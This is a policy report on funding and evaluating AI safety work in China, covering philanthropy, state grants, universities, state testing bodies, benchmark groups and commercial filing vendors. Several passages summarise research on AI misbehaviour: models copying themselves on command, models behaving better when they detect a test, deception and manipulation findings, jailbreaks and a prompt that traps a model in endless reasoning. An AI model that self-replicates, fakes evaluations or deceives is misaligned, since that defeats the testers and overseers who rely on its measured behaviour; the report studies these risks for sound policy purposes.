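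### What 1 per cent would buy

One per cent of the donations for scientific research would be 146 million yuan a year, or about $21 million. That is less than a thousandth of all Chinese giving. If a small team of model testers costs $250,000 a year, this money would pay for more than 80 teams.

The 146 million yuan would be a respectable sum in the West too. Coefficient Giving granted $22.7 million to Epoch AI and $36 million to Redwood Research. The AI Safety Fund, which four American developers and several philanthropies set up in 2023, had a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project, which funds research worldwide, with £15 million (about $20 million), according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. These are one-off sums, though some will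 last several years, whereas the 146 million yuan would arrive every year. But they are only a few of the grants that Western groups receive.

The donation figures do not show how much Chinese donors already give to AI safety. The "scientific research" category covers fields from cancer to astronomy, and a gift to a university's AI safety centre might be listed under education. A gift to a group registered as a company, such as Concordia AI, would not appear at all, because *Giving China* counts only what social organisations and the Red Cross receive.

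### Where the donations go

Individuals gave 66 per cent of American donations in 2024 and corporations 7 per cent, according to The NonProfit Times' *Giving Hit $592.5 Billion In 2024, Beating Inflation*. In China, companies dominate giving. A corporate foundation has less freedom to back an odd idea than the wealthy individuals who funded early American AI safety work, because its board usually includes executives who have to consider how a grant will look to customers and officials.

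Alibaba, Tencent, Ant Group and ByteDance are among the companies most likely to understand AI safety, but they all develop models. If one of them paid for most of an evaluator's work, the others would have good reason to distrust the results. Several developers could pay into a common fund alongside other donors, as happened with the AI Safety Fund, but someone other than the developers would have to choose the recipients.

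Technology companies have also been in trouble with the government recently. In November 2020 regulators halted Ant Group's share listing, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. During 2021, as Xi Jinping urged the rich to do more for "common prosperity", Alibaba and Tencent each promised 100 billion yuan for social causes such as rural development and healthcare. A company that gives partly to stay on good terms with the government will prefer causes the government has already endorsed. Research into AI risk has become more respectable since then, but funding a village clinic is still safer than funding an organisation that might embarrass a ministry or a national champion. This is a guess about donors' motives, which few would confirm in public.

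Universities are an exception to the general decline. Caixin's *Mega Donations Push China’s University Fundraising to Historic High* (2026) reports that university foundations received 12.17 billion yuan in gifts of at least 10 million yuan in 2024, about 2.3 times as much as in 2023 and the most since records began in 2015. Peking, Tsinghua and other top universities took 61 per cent of large donations in 2022 and 2023, according to Caixin's *Major Public Universities Pocket Lion’s Share of Education Donations in China* (2024). Donors to Tsinghua get a receipt and some prestige, and no official will question their choice of recipient.

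Donors also make gifts to education that are not tied to one university. The carmaker BYD launched a 3 billion yuan education fund in 2024, although China's 100 leading philanthropists gave or pledged 13.2 billion yuan that year, their lowest total in almost a decade, according to The Diplomat's *2024 Was a Dismal Year for Chinese Philanthropy* (2025). Even in that year, 1 per cent of the total would have been 132 million yuan.

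Some Chinese technology companies fund research that may take years to produce results. In 2022 Tencent committed 10 billion yuan over ten years to the New Cornerstone Science Foundation, which gives selected scientists five years of flexible funding for basic research. Ant Group finances a research fund with the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional society. The fund's 2026 programme on artificial general intelligence includes topics such as training large models more efficiently. Applicants must work full-time at a university or research institution and either have a doctorate or be qualified to supervise graduate students, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* (2026). An engineer who left a developer to start a small testing group would not qualify.

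There seems to be no publicly announced Chinese gift on this scale for AI risk research. The best candidate is the money behind Tsinghua's AI safety hub, but nobody has named the donor. Some people in China do give anonymously on the necessary scale. In 2022, according to Chinese press reports, an employee of High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, gave 138 million yuan to charity under the name "An Ordinary Little Pig". A gift of that size could fund dozens of safety researchers for a year.

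### State grants that cover AI safety

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the main public funder of basic research, and some of its programmes pay for work that AI safety researchers would recognise. One 2024 programme included the theory of making models secure and controllable, and methods for aligning generated content with ethical values, according to NYU Shanghai's *2024 NSFC Special Program “Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence”*. NSFC planned to support 10 to 15 projects for two years, with an average of 2 to 3 million yuan each. The whole programme would cost 20 to 45 million yuan, and that also had to cover other subjects, such as models for particular industries. The average project would get at most 1.5 million yuan a year, or about $215,000, which would pay for several students but not much computing.

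Other grants cover safety without using the word. An NSFC programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI responds to weaknesses in deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Its guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), lists poor robustness, poor explainability and a heavy dependence on data. A researcher studying why a model's safeguards fail could reasonably apply. But the programme's stated purpose includes supporting China's leading position in international technological competition, so applicants would be wise to explain how their work would improve models.

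The government's larger National Science and Technology Major Program on Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence is less promising. *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, the guide to its first public round of 2026, lists six tasks, nearly all of them about using AI for scientific discovery. The tasks allow for up to 43 projects, including 18 to build AI agents for fields such as drug development and high-energy physics. Only three projects are mainly about safety, and all three are for the same task.

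That task is to detect and repair "scientific hallucinations". The winning teams must build tools that catch at least 90 per cent of fake citations and reduce the average hallucination rate by at least 15 per cent. They must also deal with infeasible experiments, poisoned outside tools, and errors that grow as several agents work together. The guide calls part of this "mechanism alignment", meaning that a model's reasoning should agree with scientific laws. This is different from the alignment research done in Berkeley. A model could pass every test in the guide and still help someone make a pathogen if its chemistry was right and its references were real.

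This was only one round, and other public programmes may give safety more room. But more than one office emphasises scientific discovery. The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes an NSFC call with the same priority and fairly modest individual grants.

NSFC has one scheme that seems well suited to unfashionable safety research. Its information sciences department invited proposals for "non-consensus" projects, with a deadline of 19 September 2026 (*国家自然科学基金委员会信息科学部关于征集2026年度重大非共识项目立项建议的通告*). These projects must be important, risky and so controversial among experts that they would struggle to get through normal review. Each can receive 1 to 10 million yuan over up to five years, and a promising one can apply for more. This is the nearest public equivalent in China to the patient American patrons Labenz described. A study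 of whether future models might hide their abilities from testers would have been a natural candidate.

### Whether an independent group can apply

NSFC gives its grants through "host institutions", which CSET describes as universities, research institutions and other organisations that do research in China and have registered with the foundation. A safety group that is legally a social service organisation might be able to register, but a company probably could not, because the governing regulation limits hosts to public-interest bodies.

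Under NSFC's *2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南（上册）*, a researcher at a group that is not a host institution can apply through a university that signs a written contract to act as host. The researcher needs experience of basic research, plus one of the following: a doctorate, a senior professional title, or recommendations from two senior people in the field. This route is open only for General Program grants and the most junior of the three grants for young scientists, so it can't be used for the 2024 programme's successors, and probably not for the non-consensus scheme either.

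The other option is to join a university's project as a cooperating unit. The group must be an independent legal person based in China, which does not exclude companies. Most projects can have no more than two such partners. The university signs an agreement with the group, transfers the group's share of the money and supervises its spending. The university can ask to see the accounts, and the group may not pass the money on to anyone else. Any money left at the end of a successful project stays with the university.

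An independent group in China can receive public research money, but only as a junior partner unless it becomes a host institution. For example, a Tsinghua professor who wanted an outside team to test a new safeguard could name the team in the grant application and give it part of the budget. The team would still have to find a professor who wanted its help, and it would lose the money if it fell out with the university.

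Two other rules could hinder AI safety projects. Pay for researchers hired for a project is based on the average local wage in research and technical services, which makes it hard to compete with AI developers for staff. Applications must not contain secret or "sensitive" information, and the host institution has to screen for it. It isn't clear how a university would treat a proposal that explained how to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a well-known Chinese model, though a cautious research office might ask the applicant to choose a different example.

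The national programmes are open to more kinds of organisation. Universities, research institutes and companies registered in the mainland can apply to the brain science programme, according to NSFC's *国家自然科学基金委员会关于发布“脑科学与类脑研究”国家科技重大专项2026年度项目申报指南的通知* (2026), and the AI programme probably follows similar rules. Project leaders in the AI programme need a senior title or a doctorate, must have been born in 1966 or later, and must spend at least six months of the year on the project, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026). Foreign scientists can lead projects if a mainland institution employs them.

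A nonprofit would struggle to raise the matching money that the AI programme requires. Every task needs at least four yuan from other sources for each yuan from the state. A group that wanted 2 million yuan of public money would first have to find at least 8 million, more than twice the $500,000 that might support a small team for two years. A large developer could find that sum easily, but a nonprofit could probably get it only from a developer, and would lose its independence by doing so.

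A Chinese evaluator could take some money from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and stay independent, as METR does with British government money, but it would first need a larger donor.

### Calls for a minimum share

Chinese scientists have asked for more than these programmes provide. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed a statement at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. It called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion. Statements with prominent Chinese signatories rarely mention nonprofits. Concordia AI's spring 2024 report said that minimum funding for safety research had become a recognised topic among Chinese experts.

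A third would have meant 14 of the 43 projects in the AI programme's first round of 2026, instead of three. The change would be even larger for developers. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026. One per cent of that would be $120 million, nearly six times the 146 million yuan from donors.

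A rule requiring a minimum share of spending on safety would not necessarily help independent groups. A developer could meet it by hiring more people for its own safety team, and a ministry by giving more to Shanghai AI Laboratory. The rule would also give companies a reason to relabel existing work. Under a broad definition of *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, a developer could count the staff who check a chatbot's political answers. To support outside evaluators, the rule would need to reserve some of the money for organisations that neither the developer nor the state controls. Nobody in government appears to have proposed that.

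Concordia covered government funding for safety and alignment research in the seventh issue of *AI Safety in China*. AI safety funding was again among the newsletter's topics on 15 October 2026, ten days after Corvino complained in an essay about the lack of money for independent researchers.

### Scarce money or tied money

The growth of university research suggests that funding exists but is tied to institutions. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025, and 20 of the 28 main research groups were at universities, according to EconoTimes. The rules for public grants and for Ant Group's fund also favour people with university posts.

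A university can publish many safety papers with little safety funding, because professors already have salaries, students do much of the work, and a paper on a new way to bypass safeguards may need little computing. But testing a frontier model thoroughly for dangerous abilities takes engineers, specialists in fields such as biology, and a lot of computing. A grant of 1.5 million yuan a year would cover little of this.

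Another reason to doubt that institutions are the whole explanation is that any Chinese donor who cares about AI risk can give to a university today, with a tax receipt and very little political danger. If donors wanted to support safety and lacked only suitable independent groups, they would be making large gifts to university safety centres. Tsinghua's hub may be the first to receive one. So the problem seems to have two parts. Few Chinese donors have chosen AI safety as a cause, and most of the money that reaches the field goes to people inside universities and state laboratories. Letting independent groups compete for grants would solve only the second part.

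It would help to know how well funded the university groups are. If professors at Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University say they have to drop important experiments for lack of money, then money is scarce everywhere. If they have money but cannot find enough good people to hire with it, while small groups outside the universities cannot pay one salary, the problem is who can receive funding. NSFC's award records would also show whether any private nonprofit or company has received part of a grant for model safety work.

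A donor could settle much of the question by announcing a 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) competition to test open-weight Chinese models for dangerous abilities. Companies, nonprofits and university teams could all enter, with the same judges and the same right to publish. The competition would need a lawful way to pay each kind of winner, perhaps a contract for companies and a grant for everyone else. Several strong entries from outside the universities would suggest that capable people had been waiting for money they were allowed to receive. If only professors entered, the donor would have to find out whether others were afraid to enter or whether China's best safety researchers were happy in their current jobs.

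## Whether universities and state institutes can substitute

Most Chinese AI safety groups are at universities and state laboratories, because the money and jobs are there. If these institutions do the same work as METR or Redwood Research, it may not matter much that China has so few nonprofits. Their research is the best argument that they can substitute for nonprofits.

### The growth of university research

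Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety and the groups that write them. It counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month in the six months before its spring 2024 report, and 57 in April 2026. Conference deadlines can distort a single month's count because researchers rush to finish papers before them, but April 2026 does not look unusual. Labenz, who drew on the same database for The Cognitive Revolution, put output at 50 to 60 papers a month by the middle of the year. He guessed that the United States and other English-speaking countries produced between 50 and a few hundred.

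The number of groups is harder to interpret. Concordia identified 11 key groups in 2024, about 31 in 2025 and 28 in 2026. The 11 had each written a substantial portion of the papers, whereas Tse described the 31 as groups with at least a few papers. The drop to 28 may therefore reflect another change of definition, since the number of papers kept rising. Most of the 28 are at universities, but the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten, according to EconoTimes. These figures don't measure quality, so a short paper on a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) counts as much as a two-year study.

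University researchers have also published findings that were probably unwelcome to developers. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai released *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. They gave one model from Alibaba and one from Meta the tools to operate a computer, then told each to make a working copy of itself. Alibaba's model succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's in five. OpenAI and Google had reported that their own, stronger models posed little risk of this kind. A real escape would be harder, because in the experiment the model's files were already on the machine and nobody was trying to stop it. Other Chinese researchers have since tried to quantify the risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

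Fudan researchers followed this in May 2025 with *Evaluation Faking*, about models that behave better when they detect a test. This behaviour was more common in larger models and in those trained to reason at length. Giving a model a simple memory made it 2.3 times as likely to detect a test and raised its safety score by 19 per cent. This is a problem for anyone who sells or relies on safety scores, including the Chinese state bodies that issue certificates.

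Researchers at Peking University found a simpler flaw, according to ChinAI. The phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree" made DeepSeek's R1 reason without stopping, and strings of random characters could do the same. An attacker could use such prompts to waste a company's computing power. The researchers named the model, although R1 had made DeepSeek famous. There is no public sign that any of these researchers got into trouble.

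Labenz found that many of the Chinese papers closely resembled Western ones. *DeceptionBench*, for example, covers much the same ground as Apollo Research's work on deception. Chinese universities may therefore be good at extending safety research while still depending on independent groups abroad to decide what is worth studying. But at an event around the World AI Conference in July 2026, Labenz saw a Chinese team present a way to confine dangerous knowledge to particular parts of a model and switch those parts off. It was very similar to a method that the American company AE Studio had just developed with Anthropic, and he thought the Chinese team had arrived at it independently. Chinese researchers also pay a lot of attention to robots. *When Alignment Fails*, from November 2025, showed how to attack the models that control them, and a paper in April 2026 offered a defence.

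### The Tsinghua hub

The AI safety hub at Tsinghua's College of AI is meant to host this research. Its founders named Constellation, LISA and Singapore's AI safety hub as models. They want to send students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing for residencies, and the founding board includes a European professor who is moving to the city. Labenz found no English-language coverage of the launch.

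The hub has influential connections, including the dean of the college, Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award. In 2026 he, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists signed a declaration after talks in London on preventing AI-enabled attacks, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). A young researcher who wants advice, computing power and introductions would probably do better at the hub than at a struggling nonprofit.

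However, a university may struggle to produce new organisations as Constellation and LISA do. A resident at Tsinghua with an idea for a new evaluator would still need a supervisory unit or a company licence, and would find it easiest to stay and become a research assistant. If two or three groups leave the hub and set up on their own over the next few years, it will have become the kind of place its founders admire, rather than a good graduate programme whose alumni all join Tsinghua laboratories or developers.

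Beijing has another new centre, the Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment" means keeping systems much more capable than people in line with human intentions. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads the laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Superalignment is about as speculative as any AI safety research done in Berkeley, so Chinese institutions are evidently willing to back some long-term work.

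### Testing by state bodies

Among the state bodies, Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone furthest in testing for catastrophic risks. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which resembles the safety frameworks of Western developers. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark intolerable dangers. A model that crosses neither can go into ordinary use, while one that crosses only a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend deployment or even development. The framework builds on the principle that safety should rise in step with capability, which the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed a year earlier as the "45-degree line".

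The laboratory then tested about twenty Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and a few reasoning models crossed the ones for deception or self-replication. In biology and chemistry, the testers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line.

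The laboratory probably would not have published this if it cared only about promoting Chinese AI. But it has no authority over other developers, and if it had found that an Alibaba model crossed a red line, Alibaba could have ignored the finding.

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tests more regularly. It launched its safety benchmark in April 2024 and recruits developers with the help of an industry alliance. The first round of 2026, scheduled for June and July, covered products from coding models to AI smartphones.

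In July 2025, CAICT released ratings of 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", the safest category. ChinAI found that CAICT had anonymised most of its results, so a business choosing a coding assistant would probably learn that two of the 15 were high-risk but not which two. CAICT also reported that one model, identified only as a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, gave harmful answers at a 200 per cent higher rate when testers tried to manipulate it.

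These tests cover more than political content. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A nonprofit would gladly have published that finding, but it would probably have named the models.

A second institute under the same ministry is building its own benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 because it considered existing frameworks inadequate. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. These are very likely the risks listed in the national standard for generative AI, which leaves out loss of control and help with weapons. The institute does plan to test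 how well models resist jailbreaks, which matters for almost every kind of misuse.

### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, does no testing of its own. It launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first, and "network" describes it more accurately than "association". It brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Singer and colleagues compare it with the institutes in Canada, France and India, which also joined existing bodies together.

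Another member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which is under the industry ministry and has done little work on AI. It coordinates more than twenty industry organisations, including the semiconductor association, and part of it works for the military industry. Singer and colleagues were surprised that it was a member, and suggest it may be there to argue for development against the safety experts.

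CnAISDA has good people for its main job of representing China abroad. They include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council. In July 2025 the association hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Concordia AI. It also advises the government. Its leaders say that they have official support, which Singer and colleagues believe, but the exact relationship is unclear. The same three researchers were still writing about the obstacles to its influence that October, in Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

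CnAISDA does not seem to have acquired any testers in 2026. Its leading figures appeared more often under other organisations' names. Yao signed the London declaration as a Tsinghua dean, and Xue spoke at Concordia's safety forum in Shanghai, which *AI Safety in China* covered in August. When Singer and colleagues studied the association, its telephone number and address were both at Tsinghua, so a foreign official who calls it may reach someone on the same campus as the new hub.

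### How independent they are

None of these bodies passes all four tests of independence, though a university group comes fairly close on some of them.

| | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Who gives access to models | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | The university, under Party leadership | Mostly public grants, with some company money and gifts | Nobody for open-weight models; the developer for others | The university, and indirectly whoever awards grants |
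| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Presumably its government backers | Mainly the state | As above, and it has full access to its own models | Its director and the government |
| CAICT | The industry ministry | The ministry, and perhaps its customers | Companies that register | CAICT and the ministry |
| CnAISDA | Its members, with an unclear government role | No apparent budget of its own | It does not test models | Its members, and probably the government |

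The great advantage of university groups is that they can use open-weight models. The Fudan team did not need Alibaba's permission to test whether the company's model could copy itself, and Alibaba could not retaliate by withholding its next model. A tenured professor with a few graphics cards can be quite independent in practice, even at a state-owned university.

If CAICT named the models that did badly, their developers might not register for the next round, and it could lose the cooperation that makes regular testing possible. METR also depends on developers for access, but it can decide for itself that a finding is worth a dispute with them. CAICT would also have to consider the ministry's view.

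### Conflicts of interest

Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own large models, evaluates other developers' models, and helps to decide how models should be evaluated, since Zhou also chairs the national working group on AI safety standards. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, which could save developers from repeating the same tests in several countries. But a foreign government would want to know who had tested the laboratory's own models, and whether the testers had been free to fail them.

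Developers also help shape the rules. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that 10 of the 17 companies that had signed China's voluntary AI safety commitments also had input into the generative AI standards. These companies know how the models work, so excluding them would have been foolish. But no organisation representing users, or anyone else with a reason to want stricter rules, had comparable influence.

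Sometimes a competitor helps with the tests. CAICT examined DeepSeek's R1 with Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate that trains its own models. They found that 6 per cent of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and described this as a new type of content risk. This was one of the few cases in which CAICT's report named the model. The finding may be sound, but a reader would trust it more if a rival had not helped produce it.

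Tsinghua's success in producing AI founders makes it harder for its researchers to publish findings that could hurt those founders' companies. The founders of Moonshot, Zhipu and Baichuan and a co-founder of ModelBest, all developers of large models, either teach at Tsinghua or studied there, as 大象财局's *中国AI，一条没断过的清华血脉* (2026) points out. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, is a professor there. Suppose a doctoral student at the safety hub finds an easy way to get Zhipu's latest model to help with a cyberattack. The student might have taken Tang's course, and might hope for a job at Zhipu or need the votes of Tang's colleagues for a post at the university. The student might then pick a different model for the paper, even if nobody forbade publication.

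Conflicts of interest matter more at Chinese universities because people there have fewer other places to go. American professors also start AI companies, and Stanford is at least as close to its local industry as Tsinghua is to its own. But a worried student at Stanford can take a finding, or their career, to a nearby nonprofit.

Public grants are another source of pressure, because the officials who award them work for the same government that sponsors the national champions. This may not affect research on jailbreaks, but a grant to study whether a ministry had approved a dangerous product would be harder to get.

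No public evidence shows that any of these conflicts has led a Chinese group to suppress a result. The Fudan and Peking University papers suggest that the pressures are weaker than one might fear, at least for technical findings about a single model. The best check would be to look at which models Tsinghua researchers test. If they find fault with Zhipu's models about as often as Fudan researchers do, the conflict is probably not distorting their research much.

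### Powers that no nonprofit has

Defenders of the Chinese system can reply that regulatory power is more useful than independence. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request and to give them technical support. The Cyberspace Administration can also block a product from the market. In theory, the Chinese state could examine every powerful model in the country before anyone used it and stop the ones that failed. Safety campaigners in Washington have not secured controls that strong.

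Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT test models for dangerous abilities, but developers can decline to take part in CAICT's tests or to act on the laboratory's results. The Cyberspace Administration can compel companies to cooperate, but its filing process concentrates on content. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, the rules do not require regular red-teaming of the most advanced models, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Instead, the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on "timely reporting to the government".

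This may be changing. *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that the regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology. It also covered Zhipu's decision to release GLM-5.3 in stages, though the regulator may not have prompted it. If the Cyberspace Administration made Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests a condition of filing, China would have a stronger system of pre-release testing than any nonprofit could provide.

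Private testing also has some advantages. A developer may be more candid with an official than with a critic, and can fix a dangerous flaw before attackers learn of it. Executives at one large Chinese technology company told Labenz emphatically that they cared about catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear ones, and the company may well be testing for them.

But outsiders have to take this on trust. The American research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result that researchers could match to the model, and only nine had one by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of the 857 models.

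The 3.6 per cent figure makes Chinese developers look worse than they are, because it gives a minor variant from 2022 the same weight as a flagship from 2026. Labenz found that five of ten companies publish some kind of safety evaluation. Even so, for several years the state has had the power to demand test results, and it has not used that power to make them public. A hospital in Chengdu or a bank in Jakarta that downloads one of these models cannot find out what the regulator knows about it.

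### Which functions they can take over

Universities are already a good substitute for research nonprofits. They produce a lot of papers, some of them unwelcome to developers, and they train far more people than a nonprofit could. The remaining doubt is whether their research is original. One could test this by counting how many Chinese papers from a single year raised a question that Western groups later took up. If almost none did, China would still be relying on other countries' nonprofits for its ideas.

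State bodies are better placed than nonprofits to write standards. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report from a major Chinese standards body that maps 11 threats from AI agents and proposes eight new standards. A nonprofit could write the same report, but developers would have less reason to read it. CnAISDA can also represent China abroad better than a private group could, since foreign governments mainly want to know what the Chinese government thinks. State bodies are weaker in their choice of subjects. China's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, for example, mention frontier risks only briefly.

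Universities and state institutes partly substitute for independent organisations in testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the universities test for the right dangers and name the models, but the timing depends on when they have a paper to write. CAICT tests on a schedule but usually withholds the models' names. To substitute fully, a public institute would have to test every major Chinese model for help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control within a few weeks of its release, and publish the results by name. CAICT could do much of this next summer by adding names to its tables and testing for more risks. The argument for a Chinese METR would then be much weaker.

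The state has the legal power to examine unreleased models and monitor how developers use them internally, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it does. A single published case of officials delaying a launch because a model was too useful for making a pathogen, or too hard to shut down, would be strong evidence that they make such checks. The 2023 launch delays are not evidence of this, because officials were still writing their general rules for chatbots at the time.

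Universities and state institutes are poor substitutes for independent organisations in holding particular companies and officials to account. A professor can show that a DeepSeek model has a flaw, but is in a weak position to ask why DeepSeek released it or why the regulator approved it. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory are even less likely to ask, since the answer might embarrass the government that funds them. The commercial testers have no such ties to a ministry, but they may be reluctant to criticise their customers.

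## Whether Chinese benchmark groups and private evaluators can fill the gap

Organisations other than universities and state institutes also test AI models in China. Benchmark groups publish rankings, private firms sell testing and paperwork to developers, and Concordia AI scores frontier models on its own initiative. Any of them could in principle publish results that a developer would rather keep quiet, but whether they do depends a good deal on who wants the results and who pays for them.

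### SuperCLUE and its lapsed safety test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. SuperCLUE, one of the leading Chinese benchmarks, appeared in May 2023, when dozens of Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT. According to ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*, university researchers built it, many of them from Westlake University in Hangzhou. CLUE, the group behind the benchmark, received more than 20 requests for evaluation within two days of the launch (CLUE, 2023). In its announcement, the group invited other developers to apply and did not mention a fee.

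By April 2024 SuperCLUE was putting 2,194 questions to each of 32 models. The roughly 70,000 answers were too many to mark by hand, so four AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, scored them from one to five. When the team checked the marks on 100 questions, it agreed with the AI judges about 94 per cent of the time. That is good enough for a general ranking but less reassuring for safety, where a tester may be looking for the one answer in a thousand that would help somebody make a weapon.

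The group had released a separate safety benchmark in September 2023, described in *SC-Safety* (2023). It has 4,912 open-ended questions on "traditional safety", "responsible AI" and instruction attacks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. Most models did worse in the second round of a conversation than in the first. This matters because people who want something forbidden seldom give up after one refusal. The Chinese models were about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which *SC-Safety* attributes to their probably having understood Chinese regulations and ethics. A good score therefore partly reflected a model's familiarity with local rules. The test also graded only what models said, so it could not show how much help an attacker would get after bypassing the refusals.

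The safety benchmark then lapsed. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter ChinAI, looked for updates in mid-2025 and found none since January 2024, although SuperCLUE was updating its other benchmarks about weekly. Of the three Chinese safety benchmarks he checked for ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, only CAICT's was still producing regular results. He thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh, since SuperCLUE had, for example, published a different security benchmark, which includes jailbreak prompts, in December 2024. Its partner on that benchmark was a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so even a benchmark group that began in universities may work closely with the state.

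SuperCLUE's participants seem more interested in advertising. In July 2026 the marketing technology company Tec-Do (2026) announced that its model had scored 86.43 on a SuperCLUE test of how well models understand video advertisements. The test also included models from ByteDance, Google and Xiaomi. Tec-Do said that hundreds of companies and research institutions had taken part in SuperCLUE's evaluations, but did not say whether they had paid.

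SuperCLUE depends on the interest of the companies it ranks, even if they pay it nothing. A company whose model scores well on advertising tasks will tell its customers, but one whose model ranks last at refusing to explain nerve agents will want the result to go unnoticed. This may be why the safety ranking lapsed while the commercial ones multiplied, though the researchers might also have lost interest. If SuperCLUE published its sources of income, outsiders could tell whether it is closer to a university project or a marketing service.

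### What the filing vendors sell

The government's filing requirement has created a market. By the time ChinaTalk looked into it, there had been more than 6,000 filings, and Alibaba alone had 67 products and algorithms on the register. Every applicant, whether Alibaba or a five-person startup, needs a safety report of more than 100 pages, a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, and a large bank of test questions.

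ChinaTalk's reporter searched Taobao, China's largest shopping site, for help with a generative AI filing. He posed as a member of a student startup at Peking University that had adapted one of Alibaba's models. The first sellers asked technical questions he could not answer and stopped replying. With a better cover story, he got quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan for a full filing. Filings for recommendation algorithms cost less.

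One vendor offered to write the documents in 15 working days, after which the regulator would need about four months. The startup would be responsible for improving the model. If the regulator finally rejected the application, the vendor would refund the whole fee. Other vendors promised to keep revising the documents until they passed.

This service is useful to a small company, because a failed application can delay a launch by up to a year. It may also pay for itself, since many cities give registered companies grants or cheap computing, sometimes worth more than a million yuan. But a vendor can do the job well without learning anything about how the model could be misused.

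### RealAI and the larger firms

Besides paperwork, RealAI sells services that include attacking a model to find weaknesses, filtering its output and monitoring it after launch. It also does research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on loss of control, and ChinaTalk rates many of its papers highly. Model testing is only part of its business. TMTPost's *China’s RealAI Launches World’s First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool* describes a product for ordinary users that checks whether a face in a video is genuine. ChinaTalk gives a price range for the Taobao sellers but not for RealAI, so it is hard to say what a serious commercial test of a frontier model costs in China.

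A competitor, BotSmart, helps companies with filing and tests models for "ideological alignment". It uses its own model to grade other companies' models. Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase also offer safety services, often as extensions of their cybersecurity products. Baidu and ByteDance are major AI developers, so a smaller company that hired one of them would be showing its unreleased model to a rival.

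Some of this work covers the dangers that concern researchers abroad. Zhipu has said that it uses NetEase's services to assess dangerous capabilities before it releases a model, and SenseTime, another Chinese developer, has signed a cooperation agreement with RealAI. The Zhipu case shows that a leading Chinese developer will hire an outside firm to test for dangerous capabilities even though filing does not require it. But Zhipu chose the firm, and a customer has no duty to publish a bad report.

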